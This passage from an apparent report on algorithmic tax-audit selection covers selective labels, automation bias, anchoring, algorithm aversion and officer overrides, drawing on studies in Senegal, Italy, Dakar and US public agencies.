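An authority that trains a model on officers' results has outcomes only for the returns it chose to check. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome a model learns from. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues explain in *Refining public policies with machine learning* that it causes trouble in tax audits when the people who select returns rely on relevant facts missing from the data.

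If developers leave the unchecked returns out of the training data, the new model learns to tell returns with errors from correct ones only among the kinds of return that the old instrument flagged. It learns nothing from the 600 errors that the instrument missed. Counting every unchecked return as correct is worse, because the model then learns to treat those 600 errors as correct returns.

Suppose a model flags self-employed drivers with high mileage. Officers ask for logbooks, find gaps and disallow some journeys. The next model is trained on these corrections and gives drivers higher scores. Landlords who leave out the rent from a spare room are not flagged, so the training data contain no examples of them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines a self-fulfilling feedback loop as one in which a model leads to decisions that confirm its own predictions. The loop forms even if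 every correction to a driver's return is legally sound.

A taxpayer's history can create a similar loop. One of the Dutch selection rules uses earlier corrections, and the more often officers check someone, the more chances they have to make a correction. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* argues that when closer surveillance gives one group more recorded risk factors, wrong flags in that group rise faster than the risk factors. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants, but their wrong-flag rate for violent reoffending was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). This is consistent with the argument but does not prove that surveillance caused the gap.

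*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on selected cases can leave it arbitrarily far from the model that complete data would produce, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the predictions. The proof does not establish how large that gap usually is.

The American simulation is more reassuring about revenue. Each year, a model picked 600 returns from more than 10,000 and learned from the results. Always choosing the returns with the highest predictions recovered $43.6 million in total, compared with $12.7 million for random selection, and no other method recovered more. But this approach produced an estimate of average underpaid tax in the population that was off by 16%. An authority could keep collecting plenty of money while its understanding of who makes errors became less accurate.

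The simulation probably understates the danger, though. It started with two years of random selection, and its outcomes came from in-depth audits that the IRS had finished before the model made any predictions. A high score therefore couldn't lead an auditor to look harder, so the inflated hit rates described above could not enter the training data.

### Correcting for the returns nobody checked

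The usual correction gives more weight to the kinds of case that officers rarely check. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows why this can work with an example in which the outcome is always good in 82% of cases and always bad in the other 18%. The decision-maker sees 95% of the good outcomes but only 4% of the bad ones, so fewer than 1% of the cases it sees are bad. If each observed case is weighted by one divided by its chance of being observed, each observed bad case counts 25 times and the estimated share of bad cases returns to 18%.

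Weighting audited returns to represent all returns requires that every return had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If officers never check a certain kind of return, weighting can't make up for its absence. The reasons for selection must also be in the data. An officer who picks a return because of something in a letter may leave no record that a statistician can use. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers act on unrecorded information, the data may support only a range of possible answers rather than a single figure.

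Economists have long dealt with a related problem by modelling the selection and the outcome together. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) traces this approach to work by James Heckman in 1974. Another method uses differences in strictness between decision-makers. If cases are assigned to judges roughly at random, the defendants released only by lenient judges provide some evidence about those whom strict judges detain. Battaglini and colleagues point out that many institutions do not assign cases this way, and they instead use Italian tax returns that the authority audited in later years.

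An authority can also plan for the correction when it selects returns. Henderson and colleagues tested a method that groups returns by predicted risk and draws more from the riskier groups, but gives every return a known chance of selection. It recovered $41.5 million, close to the best result, and its population estimates were off by only 0.4% on average. But its individual estimates varied much more from run to run than those of the model that always chose the returns with the highest predictions. Black and colleagues avoided the selection problem by training on random audits.

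None of these methods fixes a wrong label. If an officer records an error in a correct return, and that kind of return has a weight of 25, the weighting counts the officer's mistake 25 times.

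## Automation bias and selective agreement with algorithms

Even an officer who knows how often a selection algorithm is wrong may show automation bias, either by following a flag that other evidence contradicts or by missing an error that the algorithm didn't flag. Psychologists measured both kinds of mistake in simulated flight tasks in the 1990s. Some more recent experiments with public officials suggest a different problem, in which people accept an algorithm's advice more readily when it confirms what they already believe.

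### Wrong advice and missing advice

Suppose a program flags a return because the mortgage interest deduction looks too high, but the bank's annual statement supports the amount. If an officer reads the statement and lowers the deduction anyway, the officer has followed a wrong output, which psychologists call an error of commission. Now suppose the officer accepts the deduction and closes the file without noticing that the taxpayer left out rental income. This is an error of omission if the officer would have noticed the missing rent when reading the return without a list of flagged points.

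*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in view while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. These students knew that the aid made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always correct. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

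| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, though they could have caught each one by checking the gauges or the map. Yet they underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

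The aid improved the students' performance overall because it was usually right, even though they did better without it on the six unannounced events.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 other students, some working alone and some in pairs. Neither having a partner nor seeing the word "verify" next to each instruction made a difference. Teaching students about the two errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. If officers respond the same way, training could make them more careful with the points on their list without helping them find an error that isn't on it.

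Those students had seconds to respond, but Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied slower decisions. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, describe this work as a first experimental test of whether officials would show the same bias. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made it, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias. They got the same result in a second study and in a third with more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants.

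This is good evidence that people don't defer to a computer just because it is a computer, but weaker evidence that they check advice properly. Someone who wrongly follows an algorithm and an expert equally often would not count as biased in this design. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it is too early to dismiss the concern, since officials may come to trust algorithms more with repeated use.

More direct evidence comes from benefits work. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

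Chatbot suggestions that were right at least 96% of the time raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. Even suggestions that were right only 53% to 73% of the time raised it by 8 points. But on the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, so people gave wrong answers to questions they would probably have got right on their own.

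The same caseworkers also ignored good advice. Caseworkers whose chatbot was never wrong got only 65% of the hardest questions right, compared with 22% for the control group. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. This explanation fits the results better than a general tendency to obey computers, which would have produced a score close to 100%.

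Unlike a chatbot that supplies an answer, a flag only sends a return to an officer. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to the list of points that comes with a flagged return. It reports a trial with staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. An AI system suggested topics to follow up in real past cases and drafted questions for the claimant or the employer, and staff could edit the questions, delete them or add their own. Staff who used the system rated it highly, but their questions were no better than those of colleagues who worked unaided, and they saved no time.

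The AI suggestions did not lower average quality either, which is mildly reassuring about errors of omission. They may also have made staff work more alike. More uniform work is useful if the suggestions are good, but people who start from the same list may also overlook the same things, and an average quality rating might not reveal this.

### Anchoring on a number

Anchoring means keeping an estimate too close to a number one has already seen. An officer might read a self-employed plumber's return and think there is a 20% chance that the car costs are wrong. With a risk score of 0.9 at the top of the file, the same officer might say 60%. Some of that increase may be justified, because a score can contain information that the return does not, and anchoring is only the unjustified part.

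An officer can also overreact to a score by counting the same fact twice. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in American child protection in which an algorithm calculated scores from 1 to 20 using past records that the workers could already read. If a taxpayer has often filed late, a tax officer may treat the late filing and a high score that partly reflects it as two separate reasons for suspicion.

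Officers who don't see a score can also anchor on other figures, such as last year's correction. Van de Vijver (2021), in *Biases in tax enforcement decision-making*, lists anchoring among the human biases that make algorithms attractive to tax authorities. A fair test would therefore compare officers who see a score with officers who have only the return and its history.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen as evidence of anchoring. Participants decided pretrial cases with or without a risk score. According to the 2026 paper, the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. But comparing decisions made with and without a score cannot show whether people anchored on the score or learned from it sensibly. To test that, researchers would have to attach different scores to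 the same file, tell participants how accurate the scores are, and measure whether their estimates shift more than that accuracy justifies.

In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers at public employment agencies predictions of how long job seekers would be out of work. The predictions were supposed to shift effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers updated their beliefs and changed how hard they worked on different cases, but not in the intended way. Similarly, a high risk score could make a tax officer more suspicious without leading the officer to ask for the document that would confirm or dispel the suspicion.

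A score's influence also seems to depend on how extreme it is. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded mid-range ones. Under simple anchoring, a mid-range score would instead pull estimates towards the middle. The transcripts can't rule this out, because a number can affect people who never mention it. Audit officers might likewise focus their discussion on a score of 0.95 but not mention a score of 0.5.

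### Looking for evidence that fits the flag

An officer can check a flag carefully and still be biased, by looking mainly for evidence against the taxpayer. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, believe and remember whatever supports an expectation. Suppose the algorithm flags the plumber's return for car costs. The officer asks for the logbook, finds three weeks missing and disallows the journeys from those weeks. The officer never asks for the plumber's invoices, which list customers' addresses and would have shown that the plumber made the journeys.

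An officer can reasonably start with the flagged item. The officer is biased if they ask only for documents that could support a correction, or read an unclear document as proof of an error. This bias is hard to detect afterwards because the file contains a request, a reply and a correction, just as it would if the officer had checked the flag and found it was right.

An officer's own account of a decision may be unreliable. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When they later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. An officer who writes up a case a week later could make the same honest mistake, and a supervisor reading the notes would have no reason to doubt them.

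Researchers could test for confirmation bias by recording what officers ask for. The Colorado trial already produced such a record, because staff wrote questions about each claim. Researchers could add a fraud flag to a random half of the files, then count the questions that might clear the claimant and those that could only hurt the claimant's case. If the flagged files had fewer questions that might clear the claimant, that would show that the flag had made staff look less for evidence in the claimant's favor.

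### Agreeing when the advice fits

Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice when it matches a prior belief or a stereotype, and discounting it otherwise. Suppose a restaurant owner and a dentist have the same risk score. An officer who believes that restaurants hide cash asks the owner for till records, but decides that the dentist's score is wrong. The officer has used judgement in both cases and may feel appropriately sceptical of the algorithm, but has treated two people with the same score differently.

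Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for selective agreement in their second study by varying the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The later study with civil servants found no such pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in other ways.

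Selten and colleagues looked at professional judgement instead of ethnic stereotypes. They gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three online scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing). In each one, the officer chose between two places to intercept the suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one. The researchers had already interviewed police officers to establish which place would seem right to a professional. For the robbery, this was the place near the highway, because robbers usually flee in fast cars.

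Officers rated their trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, at about 5.3 for recommendations that fitted professional judgement and about 4.9 for those that went against it. Each extra point of trust was associated with roughly 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, so the 0.4-point difference would raise those odds by only about 10% through trust alone. Explaining the recommendation had no significant effect on trust.

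Selten and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that police officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Officers had a fair amount of trust in the other recommendations too, with an average of 4.9, above the middle of the scale. The scenarios also had no known right answer. An officer who preferred the highway may have been using knowledge that the AI system lacked, which would make rejecting its advice reasonable. Because the analysis left out a group that received no recommendation, it cannot show how much the advice changed officers' choices.

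Even so, the study suggests that officers are most likely to catch an algorithm's mistake when it conflicts with their own expectations. If an algorithm flags people with PO box addresses and the officer also distrusts PO boxes, the officer is unlikely to object. The risk of missing a mistake is greatest when the algorithm was trained on decisions by officers with the same expectations.

### How far the experiments apply to tax audits

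None of these experiments tested tax inspectors with a risk score. An experiment with tax auditors described by the University of Exeter concerned how experience helps them deal with IT-related tax risks, such as faulty access controls. The US tax authority says that a human examiner reviews every case that AI selects. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025) reports that experts warn auditors may be reluctant to override the algorithm. The warning is reasonable, but it does not measure how often this happens.

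An audit also allows more investigation than a vignette does. The Los Angeles caseworkers answered from memory because the researchers asked them not to use outside tools. A tax officer can look up the rule and ask for bank statements, which should prevent many errors of commission. This does less to prevent errors of omission, because officers don't request documents about income they don't suspect. Where the law leaves room for judgement, a longer investigation could make confirmation bias worse by giving the officer more chances to find a fault.

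The task in *Bias in the Loop* is closer to checking a return. The researchers asked 2,784 participants to check figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports against the original tables, and to accept each figure or mark it as incorrect. Participants had the evidence in front of them, as an officer does when comparing a return with an annual statement. Auditing a business takes more work because the officer first has to find out which records exist.

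Repeated use could change the results in either direction. The automated aid in Skitka's study gave correct instructions 94% of the time, whereas most of a tax instrument's flags may be wrong. Officers who repeatedly find nothing wrong with flagged items may start to dismiss flags too quickly. But because they rarely learn of the errors an instrument misses, they may keep trusting that unflagged items are correct.

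Most of these participants also had little to lose. An officer who makes a wrong correction may face an objection from the taxpayer, and knows that the decision will cost someone money. Child protection trials do have real stakes, but the workers there are predicting future harm, while a tax officer is usually establishing what already happened. That should make a tax officer's mistakes easier to correct with evidence. (Survey participants may also pay less attention than people at work, though Gosciak and colleagues kept the 37% who failed an attention check, arguing that real caseworkers get distracted too.)

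### Telling bias from justified reliance

An officer who agrees with 95% of an algorithm's recommendations may be approving them without thinking, or the recommendations may be good. The rate of agreement does not show which is true. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, describe appropriate reliance as neither stubborn rejection nor complacent acceptance. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know which recommendations were right and what the officer would have decided without them.

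Suppose an officer working without flags judges a share a of returns correctly. With a flag, the share is c when the return really contains an error and w when the flag is wrong. If p is the instrument's precision, the officer's accuracy on flagged returns is pc + (1 − p)w. Assuming that a is the same for both kinds of return, flags improve the officer's judgement when

p(c − a) > (1 − p)(a − w)

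Flags improve an officer's accuracy only if the total gain from right flags exceeds the total loss from wrong ones. For example, an officer might judge 80% of returns correctly without flags, 90% when the flag is right and 40% when it is wrong. Flags would then help only if more than 80% of them were right. If only 22% were right, the officer's accuracy would fall from 80% to 51%.

A second officer might treat a flag only as a reason to look, so that a wrong flag lowers accuracy from 80% to 78%. Flags help this officer if precision exceeds 17%. An algorithm with 22% precision would therefore harm the first officer's judgement but slightly improve the second's. These numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes that wrongly correcting a taxpayer is no worse than missing an error, which an authority may not accept.

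In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. A researcher who measured only overall accuracy could therefore make trust look helpful or harmful by changing how often the chatbot was right.

Following a score more closely can also improve decisions. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report on a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, though part of the drop may have come from the foster placements themselves, since those children no longer lived with the families that people had reported. The researchers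 found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. The fact that the score changed the supervisors' decisions does not show that they were biased.

A tax authority could run a similar test on closed returns for which a panel of experts has established the correct assessment. It would give copies of the same return to several officers at random, some with no flag, some with a flag on the item that is wrong, and some with a flag on an item that is correct. If officers who see the misplaced flag change the correct item more often than officers who see no flag, they are following the flag even though it is wrong. If they also find the real error less often, the flag has drawn their attention away from it. Adding a high or low score to some copies would measure anchoring, and changing the taxpayer's occupation or surname would test for selective adherence. Officers would need to be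 able to request documents from the old file, as they would in a live case, and to handle enough returns to learn how often the flags are right.

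## When officers reject or outperform the algorithm

Participants in experiments often follow a wrong suggestion, but officials in real tax offices have ignored algorithms, and in one large trial they found more evasion than the algorithm did. Algorithm aversion means rejecting algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, which is different from correctly rejecting bad advice. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart because they see only that the officer did not pursue a flagged case.

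De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks where a person could in principle find the right answer, such as spotting a fault from cockpit instruments, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where everyone makes mistakes. Tax audits involve both kinds of task. Choosing which firm to audit is a forecast, while comparing its invoices with its VAT return is a check. An inspector could therefore distrust the algorithm's choice of firm and still follow its list of points to check too closely during the audit.

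In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials about the algorithmic tools they used. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Officials may not notice when a score sways them, so interviews probably understate deference. *Routinized Deference* (2025) argues that American child protection workers do default to the algorithm when short of time.

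### An audit programme split in half

Until 2017, tax inspectors in Senegal chose all the firms they audited, using rules of thumb such as avoiding small firms and firms with a recent audit. From 2018, the tax administration let economists choose some of the firms with a risk score. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and may request information for up to a year. Each tax office chose half of these cases, and the economists used the score to choose the other half. In a desk audit, one inspector works from the office with the firm's tax returns and other records. Inspectors chose 40 to 45% of these cases, and the economists chose another 40 to 45% with the score and drew the rest at random.

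The economists built the score by hand rather than with machine learning, partly so that inspectors could understand it. They matched each firm's tax declarations with customs records, government payments and, in later years, reports of sales between firms. In the last version, four indicators measured discrepancies, such as a firm declaring less turnover than its imports and government contracts imply. Six others measured anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. The economists gave discrepancies more weight because an anomaly might only mean that the firm had a bad year. They gave the Senegalese inspectors a note listing the indicators, so the inspectors, unlike the Dutch benefits officers, could find out what the score measured.

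In the latest results, Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*) found that audits selected by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by inspectors. The algorithm's audits also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

An earlier abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) gave different figures, 18 percentage points and 89%. In that version, the algorithm's audits detected about a tenth as much evasion as the inspectors' audits, compared with a little over half as much in the latest version. Preliminary results from 2022 showed no significant difference in the amounts detected, and Brockmeyer (2024) still described them as similar.

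Two World Bank reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, reran the code and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not explain why the estimate changed so much. The size of the evasion gap is much less certain than the finding that inspectors skipped more of the algorithm's cases, which appears in every version.

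The result on corruption is less surprising than it may seem, because the same inspectors still carried out the audits that the score selected and could presumably bargain over the outcome. Taking the choice of firms away from inspectors should, however, make it harder for them to spare a firm an audit in return for a bribe.

In 2024 Brockmeyer reported that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. If that still holds, the savings in time and staff were too small to make up for the evasion the audits missed. *Intelligent taxation and AI*, an overview from the International Growth Centre, also reports that firms rated audits selected by the algorithm less positively.

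### Whether the inspectors chose better or tried harder

The evasion gap may partly reflect the skipped audits. Suppose inspectors carried out 70% of the audits they chose and 53% of those the score chose. Even if every completed audit found the same amount, the score's half of the programme would detect 24% less evasion. If the 47% counts skipped audits as finding nothing, the score's completed audits would each have found about 30% less than the inspectors' completed audits. (The 70% is invented.)

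Inspectors may also have put more effort into the cases they had picked themselves. Their spreadsheets marked the cases chosen by the score or at random as "New methods", so they knew which firms they or their managers had picked. An inspector who suspects a firm enough to put it on the list has a reason to keep looking when the first documents seem fine. The experiment is a good test of what happens when an authority gives inspectors a list from an algorithm, but a weaker test of whether inspectors or the algorithm are better at spotting evaders.

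Still, the inspectors probably chose better in some respects. The firms they selected declared 53% more turnover on average than the firms the score selected. If two firms hide the same share of their sales, the larger one owes more. The score treated low declared turnover as a sign of risk, so it tended to select smaller firms. But favouring larger firms didn't require special knowledge, and the economists could have given those firms more weight in the score.

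Private knowledge is harder to build into a formula. An inspector who covers construction in one district may have seen 20 men working for a builder who reports three employees, which no customs record would show. The economists had information from third parties, such as customs, for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the preliminary results, the score's selections were more likely than inspectors' to uncover evasion at firms with such data and less likely at firms without it, as one would expect if inspectors' knowledge makes up for missing records. In an early presentation, *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas (2018) had described discretion as letting inspectors use "soft info" at the risk of misjudgement, bias and corruption.

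A more sophisticated algorithm might not have changed much. Brockmeyer and colleagues estimate that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately, and they attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. Early in the project, they also tried a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It predicted past evasion about as accurately as their own indicators. But Senegal had few digitised audit results on which to train a model, so neither finding shows what machine learning could do with better records.

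### Why inspectors skipped the algorithm's cases

Inspectors prefer to audit larger firms, which partly explains why they skipped some of the algorithm's audits. But in the preliminary results they started fewer of the algorithm's audits at almost every firm size, and Brockmeyer later reported that observable differences between the firms could not explain the gap.

Algorithm aversion may explain some of the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat a mistake, and others in which people knowingly gave up accuracy for some control over its output. Senegal's inspectors had always chosen their own cases, but now a formula chose half of them. The tax administration could not make inspectors treat the two halves equally. It put each inspector's cases in random order, and the Director General told staff to follow that order,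 but inspectors could still start with the firms they preferred.

Inspectors may also have been reluctant to start audits partly because they had to gather records on unfamiliar firms. For some desk audits, the economists gave them the firm's matched data in a readable spreadsheet, or a list of its three main risk indicators. In the preliminary results, the extra information made inspectors more likely to start an audit but did not increase what the audit found.

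Inspectors may also have skipped cases for good reasons, such as having nothing to charge, rather than from aversion to algorithms. A skipped audit has no result, so the Senegalese data cannot show whether inspectors left out the firms with the least to find. The International Growth Centre describes an Indian state where a model accurately identified "ghost firms", fake suppliers that sell fraudulent tax deductions, but enforcement did not clearly improve. Audit teams lacked the resources to follow up, and what the model was built to detect did not always match violations that officials could legally act on.

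### What a model can do with more past audits

The Italian study by Battaglini and colleagues is the main evidence that a model can improve on officials' choices of whom to audit. Battaglini's team had far more data than the economists in Senegal.

| | Senegal | Italy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxpayers | About 4,000 firms a year filing corporate income tax, about 8,000 filing VAT | Nearly 4.7 million sole traders |
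| Results of past audits | Few in digital form | 257,701 |
| Basis of the ranking | Ten indicators, weighted by judgement | About 250 variables, combined by a trained model |
| Test | Live audits | Simulation using completed audits |

Battaglini and colleagues had enough past Italian audits to train a random forest and test it on returns it had not seen. They used it to rank the audits that officials had carried out within three years of a return being filed. Dropping the 10% with the lowest predicted evasion would have lost only 3.1% of the evasion detected. Replacing them with the returns that had the highest predicted evasion among those the agency audited in the fourth or fifth year would have raised detected evasion by 39%. When the researchers ranked returns by predicted recovery instead, the same method would have raised the amount recovered by 29%.

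The 39% gain in detected evasion depends heavily on which returns replace the dropped audits. With replacements of average quality, the gain was 6.5%. When each replacement had to come from the same income group as the return it replaced, the gain was 18%. It was 83% when the estimate used predictions for returns that nobody had audited, a result Battaglini and colleagues call speculative.

Italian officials had also chosen all the replacements themselves, only later. The model put the officials' own choices into a better order, so the 39% does not show that it could find evaders whom no official suspected. Because the agency eventually audited those returns, the figure measures how much better the early audits could have been, rather than extra evasion found over the whole five years. The simulation also leaves out the step of having officials work through the model's list, which is where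 many of the algorithm's cases dropped out in Senegal.

The model's most convincing results were in identifying audits that were not worth doing. An audit cost the agency about €1,700. Officials had selected all of the 9% of audits with the lowest predicted recovery, but these brought in less than €1,700 on average, and four-fifths of them brought in nothing. The model predicted averages well but was much less accurate for individual returns. It explained only 13% of the variation in evasion between audits, which leaves considerable room for an officer who reads the file to make a better prediction.

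Most of the gain seems to come from the data rather than the choice of algorithm. An ordinary linear model raised detected evasion by 31% in the same exercise.

Results from customs inspections in Paraguay look even more promising. According to the International Growth Centre, a risk algorithm there raised the share of inspected shipments with fraud from 18% to 73% and cut full inspections by about 70%. If those figures hold up in routine use, officers who once found 18 frauds in 100 inspections would find about 22 in about 30.

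### When officials know less than the formula

A second experiment in Senegal had the opposite result from the audit study. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied the first digital property tax census in Dakar. The tax depends on what a property could be rented for, and the government had almost no reliable data on rents. In 47 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, temporary staff visited the properties and estimated their value. In 47 others, they recorded 18 visible features, such as the state of the fence, and an algorithm calculated the value from those and satellite data. The researchers also calculated values in these neighbourhoods with a simpler algorithm that used only location and built area, including the number of floors.

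For 2,289 properties, the researchers compared the results with valuations by licensed assessors. The first algorithm's values were 45% closer to the assessors' values than the staff's estimates were, and the simpler algorithm's were 56% closer. The simpler one did better because staff had entered some of the visible features incorrectly. (The researchers had trained both algorithms on assessors' valuations too, which could favour them, but versions trained on values from a survey of owners also beat the staff.)

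Staff undervalued expensive properties most. Their estimates would have taxed the most valuable fifth of properties at 1.7% of rental value and the least valuable fifth at 3.8%, whereas the tax code implies 8.6% and 4.4%. Staff also undervalued expensive properties in a test using photographs, where they could not collude with owners for a bribe, and Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that they lacked knowledge. Staff also valued the same photographed property 31% lower when the description said the owner was retired.

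The staff were still useful for the cheapest fifth of properties, where they were less likely than the algorithm to set a value too high. Staff who visit a property can ask about the rent, and their estimates came much closer to the algorithm's accuracy when they had met the owner or when tenants rented the property. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest using staff for the cheapest fifth if the government mainly wants to avoid overcharging those owners, and the simpler algorithm for all other properties.

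Knebelmann and colleagues compare their results with the audit study. Highly skilled officials chose the audits, whereas the Dakar staff were temporary workers with four days of training. The property algorithm also learned from 4,916 expert valuations of a representative sample. The economists who built the audit score had no comparable data to train it on, because they could not observe how much tax each firm evaded. The tasks also differ, because location and size explain most of a building's value and are hard for an owner to hide, while tax evaders deliberately hide what an inspector wants to know.

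The Dakar staff said in a survey that they supported using the algorithm. This may be because people are happier to give up valuing thousands of houses than deciding which firms to investigate.

### When an override helps

An override is an officer's decision to depart from the selection instrument's output. The most common kind is probably dropping a flagged case. Suppose a list has precision p. The officer drops a share d of the list, and a share q of the dropped returns contain errors. The precision of the remaining list is

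(p − dq) / (1 − d)

This is higher than p only if q is lower than p. The officer therefore improves the list only if the returns they drop have a lower error rate than the list as a whole.

In the earlier invented example, 1,400 of 6,300 flagged returns contained errors, a precision of 22%. If the officer drops 2,000 returns and 200 of them contain errors, precision rises to 28%. If 600 of the dropped returns contain errors, it falls to 19%. Dropping 2,000 at random leaves precision at 22% and saves a lot of work. A manager who sees only the precision and the shorter list could mistake this for good judgement.

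Even the successful override lets 200 errors through, so its value depends on how the officer uses the time it saves. Suppose the officer wants to replace the dropped returns with unflagged ones. In the example, about 1 in 156 unflagged returns contains an error, compared with 1 in 10 of those dropped. To find errors at the same rate in the replacements, the officer would need information that multiplies the odds of an error by about 17. A general belief that restaurants hide cash is unlikely to be that informative, but having seen a restaurant full every night when its return implies a handful of customers might be.

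An inspector who drops three small firms to audit one large one may find fewer errors but more unpaid tax, so counting errors is not enough to judge that choice. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) uses data from Pakistan to target audits by the revenue recovered immediately, the effect on the taxpayer's later payments and the cost of the audit. An officer who overrides a score that predicts only immediate revenue could be right because of either of the other two factors.

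Boston's inspections department compared its inspectors' choices of restaurants for hygiene checks with those of two algorithms. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes one as an average of the violations found at past inspections and the other as a random forest. Both gave substantially better predictions than the inspectors. But *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the department's decisions did not improve, because inspectors often overrode the recommendations. They did so partly to serve the department's other goals, but without improving outcomes.

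De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The workers answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. The tool, introduced in August 2016, gave most cases a score from 1 to 20, and workers needed approval to turn away the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child being removed from home. A technical fault then caused some of the facts about families to reach the model as zeros, which made some of the scores wrong.

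This evidence comes from real, high-stakes decisions, and it contradicts the idea that officials simply follow a score. But the errors were often small, and a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from the one the model would have given with the right data. Workers were noticing the effects of bad inputs, which is easier than noticing a flaw in the model itself. They had also heard the call and could look at the family's records.

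Overrides can also be lopsided. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An officer who drops flags on familiar, respectable-looking businesses and pursues the rest could raise the list's precision and still treat taxpayers unfairly.

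Some people are much better than others at overriding an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. If tax officers vary as much, banning overrides would waste the best officers' knowledge, but allowing overrides freely would let most officers make the audit list worse. To find out which officers override well, a tax authority would have to audit some of the returns that each officer dropped from the list.

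## How workload, targets and blame shape the officer's check

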